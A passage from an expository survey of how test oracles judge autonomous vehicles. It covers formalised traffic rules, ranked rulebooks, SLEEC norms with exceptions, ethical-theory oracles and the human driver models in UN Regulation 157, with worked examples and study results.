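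Nearly two thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule. Drivers may often break the law, or the formulas may be stricter than a court would be, but the study doesn't show which. Either way, a driverless car that passed this oracle would drive differently from most of the drivers around it. Maierhofer and colleagues think such a car need not disrupt traffic, because it can react faster than a person.

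The safe-distance rule resembles the second rule in the worked example, but its exception is narrower. The car has three seconds to restore the gap if another vehicle cuts in, and gets no extra time if the car itself shortened the gap.

### Overtaking in Germany and Britain

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz et al., 2017) formalises three German overtaking rules. A driver who pulls out must not endanger anyone following in the fast lane, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. The team's legal researchers found that the first rule permits a driver to make a following car slow down if that car can do so safely. The team therefore interpreted a car as "endangered" if the driver does not leave it a safe distance, and interpreted "obstructed" the same way. They interpreted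 "as soon as possible" as the moment when the gap to the overtaken vehicle is large enough.

A proof in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, shows that the safe-distance checker is sound and complete. Given the assumed reaction times and braking, the checker accepts exactly the gaps that avoid a collision. The proof does not establish that German courts would accept the same gaps.

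Rizaldi and colleagues ran only one trial, a simulated overtaking manoeuvre by a research planner. The car satisfied the first and third rules but broke the second, because the formula required it to start merging exactly when it became safe. When they weakened this to "merge only when it is safe", the same run passed. The weaker rule would also pass a car that stayed in the fast lane forever, which the words "as soon as possible" are meant to prevent. It might be better to allow a few seconds for the merge. Rizaldi and colleagues note that signal temporal logic could express this, unlike the linear temporal logic they used.

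Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned parts of the British Highway Code into database queries in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*. They took one clause at a time, rewrote it as a question about observable behaviour, and translated the question into logic. This works for a clause such as "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake" once somebody has chosen a minimum distance, but not for clauses about a driver's thoughts, such as the advice not to assume that you can simply follow another overtaking vehicle.

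The requirement that the road be "sufficiently clear ahead" needed a mathematical model of the whole overtaking manoeuvre, because the necessary distance depends on the vehicles' speeds and on how sharply the car pulls out and cuts back in. Harper and colleagues calculated that distance for relaxed, nominal and aggressive driving styles. They then simulated a car overtaking a parked vehicle while another car approached. The manoeuvre was safe when the oncoming car started about 76 metres away, a near miss at about 58 metres, and a head-on collision at about 36 metres.

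Checking three runs against three driving styles produced six failures in nine verdicts. The relaxed standard failed every run, including the safe one, while the nominal standard passed only the safe run. The aggressive standard required 40 metres, so it passed the near miss, in which the cars came within a metre of each other. The simulated car had driven in roughly the nominal style. When a car's intended manoeuvre is unknown, an oracle has to use an assumed one, and its verdict may depend on that assumption.

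An oracle that applies the right rule can still give the wrong verdict if its measurements are poor. Harper and colleagues analysed a video of a human driver who started to overtake and then had to pull back. They ran four checks on whether the vehicles were entering each other's stopping distances. All four passed at first, but three failed about six seconds into the manoeuvre, when an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a bend. The verdicts then briefly returned to "pass", although the danger remained. The software had trouble detecting the oncoming car because it was small in the image and it was raining lightly. The video also did not show speeds, so the team assumed that everyone was driving at the speed limit.

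These studies show that traffic law can be formalised, but they provide little evidence of how well driverless cars obey it. Human drivers or simulated traffic committed most of the violations, and none of the studies tested a commercial driverless car. The studies also cover only a small part of traffic law. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature. The Highway Code alone has several hundred rules, and Harper and colleagues estimate that a single rule could easily need five to ten checks, so a complete version might need thousands of checks.

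Each country also needs its own version. For example, a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) formalises the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. It uses defeasible deontic logic, which can represent obligations with exceptions, though conflicts between rules are still difficult to handle.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Laws are vague partly for practical reasons. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that courts have to decide cases without knowing exactly what happened, so a rule that depended on a precise gap or deceleration would often be useless to them. A driverless car records such details, which makes precise rules more useful, but someone has to add the precision that the law leaves out.

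| Wording of the rule | What the oracle checks | Study |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" at a stop sign | At most 0.1 metres per second for 3 seconds | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| "Unnecessary" braking with no vehicle ahead | Slowing by more than 2 metres per second each second | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| "Slightly higher" speed than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer and colleagues |
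| "Congestion" | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Return "as soon as possible" | Merge as soon as the gap is safe | Rizaldi and colleagues |
| "Too close" before overtaking | Less than the car's full stopping distance | Harper and colleagues |

Lawyers helped interpret the German rules, but Maierhofer and colleagues chose the numbers in the first four rows for their experiments. They call these numbers "user-defined parameters", and other users can run the same formulas with different values. Harper and colleagues likewise say that the Highway Code does not specify an acceptable distance before overtaking, so they "declare" one for their example.

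The choice can make an enormous difference. Rizaldi and Immler (2020), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, note that the Vienna Convention defines a safe distance only informally. A common way to make it precise is to require enough room for the following car to stop if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. Let $v_f$ and $v_l$ be the speeds of the following and leading cars, $b_f$ and $b_l$ their maximum braking, and $t_r$ the follower's reaction time. The required gap is then

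$$d = v_f t_r + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

The motorway study used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared for the follower and 10.5 for the leader. For two cars at 20 metres per second, this gives a safe distance of only 7 metres. In their overtaking example, Rizaldi and colleagues used a reaction time of 1 second and equal braking for both cars, which would give 20 metres. The two-second rule gives 40. A formula that Harper and colleagues fitted to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances gives about 43, because the table does not subtract the distance the car in front travels while braking.

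The smallest gap in the worked example's trace is 37 metres, so the trace would easily pass the first two standards and fail the last two. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may be reasonable for a computer, but it is very short for a person. Even so, 37% of the recorded drivers failed the 0.3-second version. Some may have failed because they were approaching slower vehicles, and the formula requires a much larger gap when the follower is faster.

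A formula can also fail to match the ordinary-language version of its rule. Maierhofer and colleagues' explanation of unnecessary braking allows a driver to brake for an obstacle ahead, but the printed formula considers only other vehicles. Taken literally, it would fail a car that braked hard for a deer on an empty road. A lawyer who approved the explanation might never notice the mismatch.

Such a mistake would be harder to detect if engineers also used the formula to build the car's planner. Research on rule compliance is moving in this direction. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on both sets of rules by Maierhofer and colleagues. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good behaviour, so if the rewards and the oracle used the same faulty formula, the car could learn not to brake for deer and still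 pass the test. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites work on using formal rules in planning and attempts to have language models translate traffic rules into logic.

### Generating oracles and writing them in a common language

Once a requirement is in a formal language, software can do the remaining work. Menghi and Gaaloul (2019), in *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models*, present a tool that does this for Simulink, a program in which engineers model and simulate control systems before writing the final software. One of their examples is a satellite that has to point within 2 degrees of its target after 2,000 seconds and stay there for the rest of a simulated day. If $e(t)$ is the pointing error in degrees, the requirement is

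$$e(t) \le 2 \quad \text{for all } t \text{ from } 2{,}000 \text{ to } 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

The tool translates the formula into a Simulink oracle that runs alongside the model and calculates a score.

Early in a project, engineers may not know exactly how the system will behave, because they have not chosen all the hardware and the sensors will be noisy. The satellite's designers, for example, knew the accuracy of its sun sensors only to within 10%. The tool can therefore run the simulation with several possible values and report the lowest score. If three runs had maximum errors of 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 degrees, a simple oracle that subtracted each error from the 2-degree limit would score them 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The design would fail with an overall score of −0.4. A positive score means the design worked with every value tried, but it might still fail with a value in between.

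Menghi and Gaaloul applied the method to 11 models from two companies, including an aircraft autopilot. They wrote all 98 requirements in their formal language, and the tool generated each oracle in 1.6 milliseconds on average. This is encouraging, but control requirements are unusually easy to formalise. A requirement like "within 2 degrees" already gives the number to check, whereas someone would have to choose one for "as soon as possible".

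The oracles can also end a test early. The score for an "always" rule can never rise as the trace gets longer, so a car that must always keep 40 metres away has failed as soon as the gap reaches 37. If the rule allows three seconds to recover, the oracle has to wait for that deadline. For the satellite, a full simulation took 83 minutes on average, and stopping at the first failure reduced this to 3 minutes. However, this experiment used test inputs that the companies already knew would fail. A passing test has to run to the end, and the oracle slows it by about 6% for the satellite and nearly 80% for the simpler autopilot model.

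Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) were concerned that the available oracles for driverless cars were hard to compare because they were tied to particular simulators. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* presents their language, in which a tester writes several scoring functions and a rule for combining them. The language can express things that should never happen, such as speeding, or should happen eventually, such as reaching the destination. It can also express events that are bad only if they last too long, such as driving on a lane marking for more than three seconds, and events in a particular order, such as braking before a collision.

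These scores work differently from robustness scores. In one example, the car loses a point for every entry in the trace at which it exceeds the speed limit. It would lose ten points for ten entries at 1 km/h over the limit, but only one for a single entry at 50 km/h over. A robustness score would be much worse in the second case, because it depends on the largest excess. Doubling the rate at which the simulator records speed would also roughly double the point penalty for the same drive.

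Evans and colleagues used their language to rewrite three existing oracles: the marking scheme for an online course on driverless cars, the rules of a 2019 driving competition, and the tests in Baidu's open-source driving software. They then scored 474 students' programs for planning a car's path, averaging 30 runs for each. The rankings were strongly correlated for one pair of oracles but only moderately for the other two pairs, so a program could rank well under one oracle and considerably worse under another.

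## What should the oracle expect when rules conflict or are silent?

A van has broken down in the only lane on its side of the road, beside a solid centre line that drivers must not cross. A driverless car comes up behind it. The car can wait, cross the line when the road is clear, or cross it in front of oncoming traffic. An oracle that checked only the rule about the line would fail both crossings and pass the car if it waited, no matter how long. If the oracle also had a rule that the car should make progress, all three options would break a rule.

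The law handles some of these conflicts through the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent greater harm. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* cites attempts to encode this doctrine so that a car with no lawful option can choose the lesser violation. But being stuck behind a van is hardly an emergency, so the oracle needs a more general way to decide which violation is lesser.

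### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose doing this with a *rulebook*, a set of rules ranked by importance. They developed rulebooks to specify how their company nuTonomy's driverless cars should behave. The same ranking can score a trace after a test, which would make it a normative oracle by IDA's definition, though they do not use the term.

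Each rule is a function $r$ that takes a trace $x$ and returns a number. The number is zero if the car obeyed the rule and grows with the seriousness of the violation. Unlike a robustness score, it does not depend on the margin by which the car obeyed. Rules can cover comfort or journey time as well as the law.

Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to how violations are scored when a car has to break a rule. If any speeding scores 1, a car that must briefly exceed the limit does not improve its score by slowing down again. Counting the seconds above the limit avoids this problem. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a slower impact counts as better than a faster one.

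To compare two traces, the oracle starts with the most important rule. The trace that violates that rule less is better, regardless of the remaining rules. If the traces tie, the oracle moves to the next most important rule.

Suppose the van does not move during the ten-minute test and a gap in the traffic appears after 40 seconds. Suppose also that the car that crosses in front of oncoming traffic avoids a collision but leaves a metre less room than it should.

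| | Collision (impact energy) | Clearance (metres too close) | Solid line (seconds across it) | Progress (seconds of delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Cross when clear | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Cross in front of traffic | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If we rank the rules in column order, all three traces tie on collision, and clearance eliminates the trace in which the car crossed in front of traffic. Waiting then beats crossing when the road is clear, because it scores 0 instead of 5 on the solid line. The oracle never compares the delays, so waiting would still rank first however long the van stayed.

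If progress ranks above the rule against crossing the solid line, crossing when clear is best, because it delays the car by 40 seconds rather than 600. If progress also ranks above clearance, the best trace is the one in which the car crossed in front of traffic, because it involved no delay and, this time, no collision.

The traces are the same in all three cases and only the ranking differs, so whoever chose the ranking has to justify it. The second ranking is the common-sense choice here, but it might not be right elsewhere, since a car that ranks progress above solid lines could cross one to get past a slow tractor. Censi and colleagues rank progress differently in different examples. Their illustrative hierarchy for a robot taxi has progress near the bottom, along with comfort, while their example of a car facing an obstacle has a rule against being blocked at the top.

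Another of their examples shows how considering blame can change what the car does. In a simulation, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher expected speed. That priority might suit a manufacturer's lawyers better than the people in the vehicles.

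### Leaving some rules unranked

A *total order* ranks every pair of rules, while a *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked. Censi and colleagues use a preorder, which also allows two rules to be equally important. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two rules that might have no ranking between them.

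Comparing traces from the top down no longer works if the rules do not form a single list, so Censi and colleagues use a more general definition. A trace $x$ is at least as good as a trace $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, some higher-ranked rule is one that $x$ violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

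Suppose that collision still ranks above clearance, and clearance above both the solid line and progress, but that the solid line and progress are not ranked against each other. Compared with crossing when the road is clear, waiting does better on the solid line and worse on progress. No higher rule separates the two traces, so neither is better. Both are still better than crossing in front of traffic, which avoids delay but does worse on clearance, and clearance ranks above progress.

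The oracle can then accept every trace that no available alternative beats. If $T$ is the set of traces that the car could have produced, the acceptable set is

$$A = \{x \in T : \text{no } y \in T \text{ is strictly better than } x\}$$

Here $A$ contains waiting and crossing when clear, but not every safe crossing. A car that ignored the first gap and crossed after five minutes would fail, because crossing after 40 seconds breaks the line rule just as much and causes less delay.

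This method requires the tester to know what else the car could have done, which may be difficult outside a simulation. It also judges a trace by its outcome, even when the car was just lucky. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, which could let an oracle score the risk a car took as well as the outcome.

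Censi and colleagues consider unranked rules useful because a regulator could fix a few important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. In one of their simulations, a car has to pass a stationary vehicle. If the rules for keeping clear of the vehicle and staying in the lane are unranked, the car may either squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Ranking clearance first makes the car cross the boundary, and ranking lane-keeping first makes it squeeze past. Adding a priority in this way never reverses a preference already in the rulebook.

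Ranking rules one pair at a time soon becomes impractical. In 2019, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. To avoid ranking 19,900 pairs, they suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen groups, which would leave only 66 pairs of groups to rank. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, also ranks groups of rules and allows the ranking to change with the driving context. According to *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, a leaflet from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the relative importance of safety, comfort, politeness and other expectations depends partly on local drivers' preferences.

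Censi and colleagues consider every priority open to discussion except human safety, which comes first. They argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

### Do people agree with the rankings?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with people's judgements. They created 92 traffic scenarios and simulated several ways of driving through each, 576 in all. They then asked 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to watch pairs of videos of the same scenario and choose the one that showed more reasonable driving. All 65 had reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test with easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

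Experts wrote the rulebook without seeing these judgements. It ranked 14 rules, putting collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first and collisions with vehicles next. Most of the simulated drives broke several rules, and only about 4% broke none, so the comparisons usually required a choice between violations.

The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mainly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. On the other pairs, its ranking matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. The median participant agreed with that preference 84.1% of the time, although this comparison slightly favours the participants because their own votes helped determine the crowd's preference.

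Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree, trained on the crowd's judgements, to rank the pairs that the rulebook could not. The first column below converts their measure of agreement into the share of participants who chose the more popular video.

| Participants in the majority | Pairs | Agreement of rulebook and decision tree with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% |
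| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8% |

Participants agreed strongly on nearly half of the pairs of drives and were almost evenly divided on about a tenth. When participants are divided, a low agreement rate isn't much of a criticism of the rulebook, because there may be no right answer, and an oracle could reasonably accept both drives. The last row is more troubling, because the rulebook and decision tree differed from the majority on about one pair in eight even when more than 90% of participants agreed.

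Some of these disagreements probably arose because the ranking was strict. In one pair, the first car drove far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Under the rulebook, being on the wrong side of the road was the more important violation, so the first car ranked higher, but all 14 participants who saw the pair chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data.

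Other disagreements pointed to faults in the rules themselves, which a better ranking would not fix. One rule seemed to require too much distance from pedestrians on the pavement, and no rule covered giving way at a pedestrian crossing.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed somewhat better with the crowd when fitted directly to its judgements, reaching 82.3%. But in one pair, the random forest selected hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle, against the choice of 29 of the 34 participants. The rulebook could not make this mistake because its top rule determined the choice. That guarantee seems more important than a few percentage points of average agreement.

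*ScenicRules* offers a compromise, in which an algorithm starts with a default ranking and swaps the priorities of groups of rules to match human preferences more closely. The ranking stays readable, but safety may not stay at the top if the algorithm is allowed to swap any two groups.

The crowd's judgements have limits as a standard. The simulations used two simple maps in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Participants only chose the better of two drives, and Helou and colleagues warn that the drives do not represent safe behaviour. An oracle built from such comparisons could rank two bad drives correctly, but it would need a separate standard to determine whether either was acceptable.

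### Rules with exceptions

People often handle conflicts by adding exceptions to a rule instead of ranking it against others. Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere have developed a language for writing such rules about social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless …", often with a time limit. Lawyers, ethicists and other people without technical training can write the rules, and software can check them.

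An exception can have its own exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains when its user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot should keep them closed and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them. The last exception that applies determines the expected behaviour. Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as a logical "or", which leads to inconsistencies when one exception follows another.

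Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the example of a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

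These two rules can conflict, even though each looks sensible. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the first rule requires a call by the third minute, while the second forbids one until the fourth. The robot cannot satisfy both, so an oracle that applied them would fail every possible response.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to 1 minute. This removes the contradiction because the robot always has time to call between the end of the ban and the alarm's deadline. But after the first minute, no rule prevents the robot from calling for help against the user's wishes, even without a fire. Adding an exception for fires instead would keep the longer ban in all other cases. Software can confirm that either repair makes the rules consistent, but people have to decide which treats the user better.

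The second rule would also prevent the robot from ever calling for help for somebody who had passed out, because an unconscious person cannot agree to anything. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception to apply only if the user is responsive, so the robot must now be able to tell whether a person is responsive.

### Finding conflicts and gaps automatically

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds such flaws before anyone uses the rules. It translates the rules into logic and searches for traces with particular properties.

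To find a conflict, the software searches for a situation in which one rule requires an action within a certain period and other rules forbid it throughout that period. In the smoke-alarm example, the action is required between minutes 1 and 3 but forbidden from minute 0 to minute 4. A rule is redundant if no trace breaks it while obeying all the others, so the software tests for redundancy by searching for such a trace. For example, a rule requiring the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request would be redundant if a second rule required it to signal as soon as it received the request and a third required it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling.

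The software can also find gaps in the rules. The people who write the rules list things that should never happen, and the software looks for a trace in which one of them happens even though the robot obeys every rule. It can only find gaps related to the dangers on the list. It also checks whether the rules are so strict that the system cannot do its job, as with the unconscious user.

Feng and colleagues tried the software on nine projects, including care robots, a drone that detects tree disease and a system that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules between them. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the software still found 62 genuine problems, including 20 conflicts and 8 redundancies. Most of the rest were gaps. The analysis took less than a minute per project.

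The conflicts would have been hard to spot by reading the rules. Each involved two or three rules and arose only under particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system could measure. Testers might not encounter such a combination for years, and when they did, their oracle could not return a consistent verdict.

One caveat about the case studies is that the people who wrote the rules also co-authored the study, although they worked separately from the software developers. The method also detects only some kinds of conflict that depend on the situation, so finding no conflicts does not prove that there are none.

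Fixing the problems still takes human effort, and later research has focused on making the software's reports easier to understand. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed irrelevant details from the reports in *LEGOS-SLEEC*. All four people who tried the new version resolved problems faster, partly because it also autocompleted what they typed.

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to explain each conflict and suggest repairs. With its help, two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics fixed all four faulty rules they were given, compared with two of four without it before the 25-minute limit. Both groups used the model first and then worked without it on a different project, so fatigue or the project's difficulty may have affected the results. A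 suggested repair can also settle a moral question without anyone noticing, as the one-minute ban might have done.

An exception can be precise, but somebody has to foresee the circumstances that call for it. A total ranking gives an answer even for combinations of violations that nobody foresaw, but the answer can be crude, as the crowd's judgements showed. Neither helps if the people responsible disagree about what matters. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient who wants privacy and asks a health monitor to stop tracking vital signs while the assessed risk is high. A doctor and a privacy lawyer could fully understand this conflict and still want different rules. Calinescu and colleagues accept that such disagreements may be impossible to resolve, and say that developers should then cancel the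 system.

### Letting an ethical theory supply the verdict

In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a test architecture in which the user chooses an ethical theory and the oracle applies it. Software generates scenarios that bring the theory's principles into conflict, runs the system under test, and compares its behaviour with an ideal. The proposal includes templates for three kinds of theory but no experiments.

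Deontological ethics judges actions by duties. In this template, each action has a value, and the system passes if its action falls short of the ideal action by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{value}(\text{ideal action}) - \text{value}(\text{actual action}) \le \varepsilon$$

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an ambulance behind it. Failing to give way has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. Suppose the car blocks the ambulance because it could move aside only by damaging another car. The ideal action was to accept the damage, so the shortfall is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, and the car fails if the tolerance is below 0.5. If the car could move aside only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance was the ideal action, so the shortfall is zero and the car passes.

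In consequentialist ethics, whether an action is right depends on its results, so this template adds up the effects on everyone involved, with a weight for each. In virtue ethics, it depends on what an exemplary person would do, so the template compares the system with a "robotic saint", which could be a model of an ideal driver learned from driving records.

These theories can disagree about the same trace. Suppose the car holds up the ambulance for two seconds to avoid scraping a parked car, and the delay makes no difference to the patient. The deontological oracle would fail the trace, since damaging a car is a lesser breach of duty than delaying an ambulance. A consequentialist oracle would probably pass it, because nobody was harmed and the parked car is intact. The virtue oracle's verdict would depend on whose driving it used as its model.

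One objection is that this approach hides a moral choice inside the test equipment. Somebody decided that blocking an ambulance is twice as bad as damaging a car, but a certifier who reads that a vehicle passed 98% of its ethical tests may never see that weighting. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) treats the choice of a moral theory for machines as an unsettled question in moral philosophy, partly because philosophers developed the existing theories for humans. It also points out that engineers who use explicit rules must choose a theory before they build the system. A tester who picks a template therefore takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without realising it.

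Akintunde and colleagues aim to make ethical concerns more transparent and to let people with little influence over a system's design test it against their own concerns. They do not claim to settle moral disagreements. In their architecture, stakeholders review a sample of verdicts and mark those they disagree with, and a learning program adjusts the ethical model until the stakeholders find nothing more to correct. Each group of stakeholders can develop its own model and use the resulting test cases in discussions with other groups.

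This seems a good answer to the charge of concealment. Any oracle for the ambulance scenario has to treat one outcome as worse than another, and a written value of −0.5 is easier to challenge than an examiner's unstated opinion. But writing the values down is only useful if they appear alongside the test results and people outside the engineering team can understand them. The review process shows only that a model matches the views of the people who corrected it. If a car passes under one group's model and fails under another's, the architecture has no step for deciding which verdict should count towards a licence.

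## Can a model of a competent human supply the expected behaviour?

The virtue-ethics template from Akintunde and colleagues judges a car against an ideal driver. Regulators and companies already use a more modest version, a *reference driver model*, which simulates a competent, attentive person. Engineers put the model in the same situation as the system under test. If the model avoids a crash and the system doesn't, the system fails. If both crash, the crash counts as unpreventable and the system passes. The model is a normative oracle in IDA's sense, though it isn't called one.

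With this method, nobody has to list the acceptable manoeuvres, because braking, swerving and slowing down early all pass if they prevent the crash. Simulating a person's response to one dangerous moment is also much more practical than relying on accident statistics. EU rules from 2022 set a target for accidents per hour, but *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, notes how hard it is to prove that a system meets such a target in all the conditions it was built for.

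### The reaction-time model in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Annex 3 explains "preventable" for three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, or the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. A crash is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it in simulation. The annex provides two models as guidance on what that driver would do.

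In the first model, the driver can only brake. Vehicles wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores a neighbouring vehicle until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. A cut-in counts as dangerous only if the automated car would catch up with the other vehicle in less than 2 seconds.

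Suppose an automated car is travelling at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), and a car doing 20 metres per second moves into its lane. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second until the automated car slows down.

| Stage | Duration (seconds) | Gap lost (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.75 | 2.2 |
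| Total | 2.5 | 15.7 |

A crash therefore counts as preventable down to a gap of 15.7 metres, measured when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The model avoids the crash at a gap of 17 metres, so a system that crashed there would fail. At 14 metres, the model hits the other car at a relative speed of about 5 metres per second, so a crash would count as unpreventable.

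A computer might start braking 0.3 seconds after the same cue, in which case it would need only 8.9 metres. Under the regulation, automated systems should prevent some crashes that people could not, and a separate clause requires them to avoid any collision that they can safely avoid without causing another. The human standard is therefore a minimum, and testers cannot use either driver model to determine whether a system has met the stricter clause.

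The example reduces a cut-in to two speeds and a gap, but real drivers change speed and direction during the manoeuvre. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation's method for making simplifying assumptions without examining them. The paper compares how the driver models perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events.

### Earlier, gentler braking

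The second model in Annex 3 is the fuzzy safety model. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so the model can treat a situation as slightly risky and brake slightly. It first checks whether the other vehicle, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had gone past. If so, it compares the gap with two distances. The "safe" distance is 2 metres more than the result of the formula in the safe-distance traffic rule, calculated with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared for the vehicle ahead and a comfortable 4 for the automated car. The "unsafe" distance replaces the 4 with 6, the hardest braking the model can use, and omits the extra 2 metres. For the two cars in the example, the distances are 92 and 58 metres. The model also subtracts a 2-metre margin from the actual gap, so its risk score is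 0 when the gap is more than 94 metres and 1 when it is less than 60. Between those gaps, the score falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the gap grows, and the model brakes at 4 metres per second squared multiplied by the score. At 77 metres the score is 0.5, so the model brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.75 seconds.

Another score, for imminent danger, starts to rise in the example when the gap shrinks to 14 metres and reaches 1 at about 11 metres, which raises the braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared. The fuzzy model therefore never brakes as hard as the reaction-time model, but it can start far sooner. The reaction-time model would not classify the same cut-in as dangerous until the gap had shrunk to 16 metres.

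The sideways check is very sensitive at long range. If the other car is 77 metres ahead and 1.7 metres to the side, and both cars are 4.5 metres long, a drift of 16 centimetres per second is enough to trigger braking. Many people would ignore such a drift, because a car wandering in its lane soon drifts back.

### Both models on real near-crashes

The regulation calls its standard driver competent and careful, but *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first study to compare the two models with people in dangerous situations, in this case cut-ins. The data came from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. It contained 685 serious cut-ins, all but three of them near-crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of these and kept 51, excluding events with distraction,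 very low speeds or little danger, and those in which the driver steered instead of braking. After further checks of the recordings, 38 near-crashes remained.

Olleja and colleagues reconstructed each event from video. They deleted the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested triggered braking and took over. The other vehicle always followed its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

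| | Human drivers | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, relative to the human | – | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Braked while the other vehicle was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

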